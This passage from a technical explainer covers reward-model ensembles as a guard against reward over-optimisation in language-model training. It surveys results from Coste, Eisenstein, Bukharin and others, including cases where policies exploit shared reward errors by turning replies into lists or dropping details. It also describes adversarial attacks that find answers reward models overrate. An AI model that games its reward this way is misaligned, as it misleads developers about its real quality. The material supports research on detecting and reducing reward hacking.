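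The labels mattered much more than the clipping. In a test on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 31% without the answer-based labels and 56% with them. In a similar test with a Llama model, accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% across five clipping ranges, and training without clipping did as well as the best of them. Fanconi and colleagues therefore call clipping a secondary design choice. They did not test training without the buffers or the extra discriminator updates, so it is unknown how much replay contributed to their results.

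Even with all three measures, the learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy. This happened more often when the discriminator judged every token instead of only the last one, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to its mistakes on individual tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on school mathematics was 85.8% when the discriminator judged only the last token and 38.4% when it judged every token, compared with 70.1% for supervised training.

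## Do ensembles help?

An ensemble combines the scores of several discriminators. This can cancel errors that differ between members, so a policy can usually optimise against an ensemble for longer before quality falls. Errors that all members share remain, and optimisation pushes the policy towards them. Most direct tests use reward models trained on preferences, but the same arithmetic applies to any learned score.

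### Average, lowest score and disagreement

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble's members. The first takes the average, and the second, worst-case scoring, takes the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted scoring, takes the average and subtracts the variance of the scores multiplied by a weight λ, so the policy loses reward when the members disagree.

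Suppose five members score three outputs whose true value is 0, and λ is 0.5:

| Output | Members' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member overrates it | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| One member underrates it | −5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| All members overrate it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two conservative rules remove the reward for an output that only one member wrongly scores high. They also heavily penalize an output that one member wrongly scores low, which may be a good but unusual answer. The shared error gets the highest score under all three rules, although no member's score for it is as wrong as one member's score for the first output.

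Taking the lowest score also requires the members' scores to be on comparable scales, but the pairwise loss doesn't fix a zero point. If one member adds 3 to every score, its score will rarely be the lowest, and the ensemble loses its protection. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies worst-case scoring to direct preference optimisation and centres each member's scores for a prompt before taking the minimum.

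### How much error averaging removes

Let each of k members make an error with variance v, and let the errors of any two members have correlation c. The variance of the average error is the sum of all k² variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of size v and k(k − 1) covariances of size cv, which gives

$$\frac{kv + k(k-1)cv}{k^2} = v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

If the members' errors are independent, averaging five members leaves 20% of a single member's error variance. If the correlation between their errors, c, is 0.5, five members leave 60%, ten leave 55%, and no number of members removes more than half. At that correlation, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation, the typical size of an error, by only 23%.

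Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same result as an effective number of members, k/(1 + (k − 1)c). This is the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more members at that correlation cannot raise the effective number above 2.

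### Why optimisation finds the shared errors

Averaging the scores of an ensemble reduces only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose each member's error has variance v, with a fraction c of that variance coming from a part common to all members and the rest from a part specific to that member. With five members and c = 0.5, averaging lowers the variance from v to 0.6v, of which the shared part supplies 0.5v. If the errors are normally distributed, the shared part then accounts on average for five sixths of the error on an output that the ensemble overrates, compared with half for a single model. Training moves the policy towards overrated outputs, as it does with any fixed discriminator, and with a larger ensemble the errors left to exploit are mainly shared ones.

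Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage from picking the highest-scoring of K outputs. If the average's error has variance V and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen output's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2V\log K}$$

apart from any constant that applies to the whole prompt. By this bound, choosing among 16 outputs with a single model carries the same risk as choosing among about 100 with five members at c = 0.5. Unlimited members would raise that number only to 256. A policy in a long training run searches through far more outputs than that, so an ensemble with correlated errors mostly delays exploitation.

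### Five reward models with different seeds

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with an ensemble as the training reward. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. The ensemble had five members, each with 44 million parameters in the main tests. All five learned from the same 46,000 comparisons and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

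The first experiment picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. All three ways of combining the ensemble members' scores raised the final gold score above the average result for a single member, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell under heavy selection when the scores were simply averaged, but not under the two conservative rules.

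The ensemble was less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. Four members did noticeably better than three, but adding a fifth helped little.

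The experiment favoured ensembles in one respect. The reversed labels were random, so the members did not learn a consistent preference from them. If human annotators reward long or polite answers, every member would learn that preference.

### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got a less optimistic result. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data. This setup let them compare pretrain ensembles, whose members come from different pretraining runs, with fine-tune ensembles, whose members share a pretraining run.

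Reward models from the same pretraining run made more similar errors. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models from other pretraining runs scored the same summaries 2.35, and models from the same run scored them 2.63. Models from the same run therefore repeated about half of the first model's 0.53-point excess over models from other runs.

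The difference carried over to the results. A larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, compared the chosen outputs with those of the supervised policy:

| Reward model (3 billion parameters per member) | Win rate, best of 64 summaries | Win rate, best of 32 assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five, same pretraining, averaged | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five, different pretraining, averaged | 90.0% | 81.6% |

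Pretrain ensembles also did best in reinforcement learning, but they didn't prevent exploitation. A larger reward model scored policies trained against the smallest reward models on the summary task. When the KL penalty was weakened from 0.1 to 0.01, the average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for policies trained against a single model and from −0.37 to −0.82 for those trained against a pretrain ensemble. A separate language model, which had not seen the preference data, detected more exploitation than the larger reward model. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble probably shares some of its errors.

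Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviors that every ensemble member rewarded. With a pretrain ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies became lists, although lists made up only 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and dropped their numbers, since a summary with few details contains few errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong way once the policy is far from the training data.

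### How independent are current judges?

In recent measurements of language models used as judges, the benefit of adding more judges fell quickly because they shared many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is worth 3.51 independent judges, and only 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

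Afrin and Shihab tested whether an ensemble of judges selects better answers than a single judge. Five judges scored 32 attempts by a small language model at each of 120 school mathematics problems, and a program checked whether the chosen attempt was correct. Choosing by the average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, against 7.5% for the best single judge. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring both reached 10.8%, too close to the average for this test to separate them. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. The ensemble's average advantage over the single judges was 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The problems were very hard for this small model, so the figures may not carry over to other settings, but the ensemble clearly missed most of the possible gain.

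### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Each extra ensemble member must score all the policy's outputs, which adds computation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the members' parameters into a single reward model. The members are copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned with different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network that doesn't work. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b outputs x whether a and b are both 1 or both −1, but averaging those two networks gives a = b = 0, so the output is always 0. Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model stay close enough together to avoid this problem. Ramé and colleagues found that interpolating between the weights of two such reward models gave an accuracy at least as high as interpolating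 between their accuracies.

On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model beat a policy trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging more models, up to ten, delayed the collapse in quality. Ramé and colleagues argue that each fine-tuning run memorises mislabelled examples in its own way, so averaging the parameters weakens this memorisation and keeps what the runs have in common. By the same reasoning, averaging would keep a shared preference for length. The method also requires shared pretraining, so it cannot use the more varied ensemble members that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

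### Searching for bad examples by disagreement

Disagreement can also supply new training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train an attacking policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second one scores very low. Its reward is

$$R_1(y) - \lambda R_2(y)$$

as long as R₁, the score from the model under attack, exceeds that model's average for ordinary answers to the prompt. Here λ is around 10, so a low second score matters most. They keep only the answers on which the two scores differ by an unusually large amount, pair each with a good ordinary answer, and label the attack as the worse of the two without asking anyone. They then retrain the reward model with about 1,000 such pairs added. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

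The attacks exposed crude errors in highly ranked reward models. One with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, and one with 340 billion gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three such models. On one of them, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but Llama 405B, a language model used as a judge, confirmed only 24%. Attacks that fool a reward model may therefore fool an automated judge as well.

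The policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the retrained reward model as with an ordinary one. In a test with a gold reward model, this policy did at least as well as policies trained on ensemble scores. The retrained model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, but fell slightly on the safety questions, from 85.4% to 85.1%. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another. The procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

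Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. The automatic labels are also a risk in safety training. If the second model scores a type of good answer too low, such as a frank reply to a medical question, retraining would teach the first model the same mistake.

### Saved discriminators in imitation learning

When developers refit a discriminator, they get a series of different discriminators without extra training. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, saved one every five iterations while a simulated robot learned to run by adversarial imitation. They separately trained a policy on the true reward and used its behaviour, from clumsy to skilled, to test all the saved discriminators. The early ones recognised poor behaviour well, but the converged one gave it a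 higher reward than good behaviour.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, although poor behaviour had by then also dropped out of the training data.

Their remedy is to average the rewards, −log(1 − D), from all the saved discriminators. To test it, they trained new policies from scratch on the learned reward, in simulations with altered gravity. They counted how often a policy update moved the learned reward and the true reward in the same direction:

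| Task | Converged discriminator | Discriminator trained with replay | Luo and colleagues' ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 26% | 65% | 91% |
| HalfCheetah | 63% | 33% | 92% |
| Hopper | 70% | 75% | 93% |
| Walker2d | 60% | 74% | 94% |

The ensemble accounts for only part of this improvement, because Luo and colleagues also removed information about how the simulated world moves from the discriminator's input. But on HalfCheetah they kept that change and varied how often they saved a discriminator, and larger ensembles generally gave better results. They used the ensemble only after adversarial training had finished, so they didn't test whether a policy would exploit the ensemble during refitting.

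Saved discriminators could help in the earlier example of a student that switches from fabrications to refusals. The latest perfect discriminator gives the fabrication a logit of 1.61, above the correct answer's 0.59. One saved when 45% of the student's answers were fabrications gives it −2.20. The average is −0.29, so the correct answer scores higher again. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the correct answer scores only slightly higher, at 1.03 against 0.95, because this reward is nearly flat at low scores.

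Taking the lowest logit would penalise the fabrication more, but it can also preserve outdated corrections. In the earlier two-output example, the reference produces A 80% of the time. Suppose developers saved one discriminator when the policy's share of A was 20% and another when it was 99%. The lowest logits are −0.21 for A and −1.39 for B, so the policy would get more reward for A even though it already produces too much of it. Worst-case scoring suits safety labels better, since correct safety verdicts don't go out of date.

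### Five small models or one large one?

Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of cost. The table gives win rates for selection and the larger reward model's average score for reinforcement learning. Both ensembles average five members with different pretraining:

| Test | Five of 220 million | One of 770 million | Five of 770 million | One of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
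| Summaries, best of 64 | 72.1% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 75.2% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | −0.82 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Assistant replies, reinforcement learning | 1.22 | 1.51 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

An ensemble of five of the smallest models lost every comparison to a single 770-million-parameter model, despite having 1.1 billion parameters in total. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (3.9 billion in total) performed about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model. When the five shared their pretraining, as they usually would in practice, the single model beat them in all four tests. The larger evaluator may be biased towards models closer to its own size, but these results suggest that a developer who can obtain a larger pretrained model should generally use it before building an ensemble of smaller ones.

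Coste and colleagues point out that a larger pretrained model may not be available, but fine-tuning an existing one several times takes relatively little compute. Their ensembles outperformed single reward models at every size they tried, so developers who already use the largest model available to them may still benefit from an ensemble.

Sharing most of the network between ensemble members reduces computation further. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on top of one model and reached a similar gold reward to three separate models, after one pass through the training data instead of three. Members that share this much are likely to make more of the same errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate low-rank adapters (small sets of trainable parameters spread through the network) resisted exploitation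 better than ensembles that differ only in the final layer.

### When disagreement fails as a warning

Suppose an ensemble has k members that score on comparable scales, each member's error has variance v, and the errors of any two members have correlation c. The members' disagreement, measured as the expected variance among their scores, is then v(1 − c)(k − 1)/k. This disagreement and the variance of the average score's error add up to v, so for a given v, lower disagreement means a less accurate average. With five members, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the disagreement from 0.4v to 0.08v but increases the average's error variance from 0.6v to 0.92v. A developer who watches only the disagreement would wrongly conclude that the scores had become more reliable.

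No calculation on the members' scores alone can detect an error they all share. If five members each give an answer a score of 1, its true value may be 1, or it may be −2 with all five overrating it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Detecting a shared error requires a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the members err.

Disagreement can also be a poor guide to quality when the outputs are ordinary. Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.05 between disagreement and gold quality for answers from a supervised policy, compared with −0.70 for answers from their attacking policy. Part of the stronger correlation is probably due to the attack selecting answers that a second reward model scores low. A penalty on disagreement may therefore add noise early in training and become useful only once the policy produces strange outputs.

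Once the reward includes a penalty for disagreement among ensemble members, the policy also learns to avoid outputs on which they disagree. In Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their average score, but only by about 20% when it optimised the uncertainty-weighted score. The second policy was also better when scored by their gold model. Without that comparison, the small increase in variance could also mean that the policy had found errors the members share.

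People can supply the missing measurement, but if they judge only the outputs on which the ensemble's members disagree, they would miss the errors the members share. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study of language reward models in which choosing examples by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. They also propose estimating the ensemble's remaining error from two outside measures of quality whose own errors are unrelated. On the mathematics problems, the margin of error with 80 pairs of answers was too wide to be informative, and they calculate that a useful estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.
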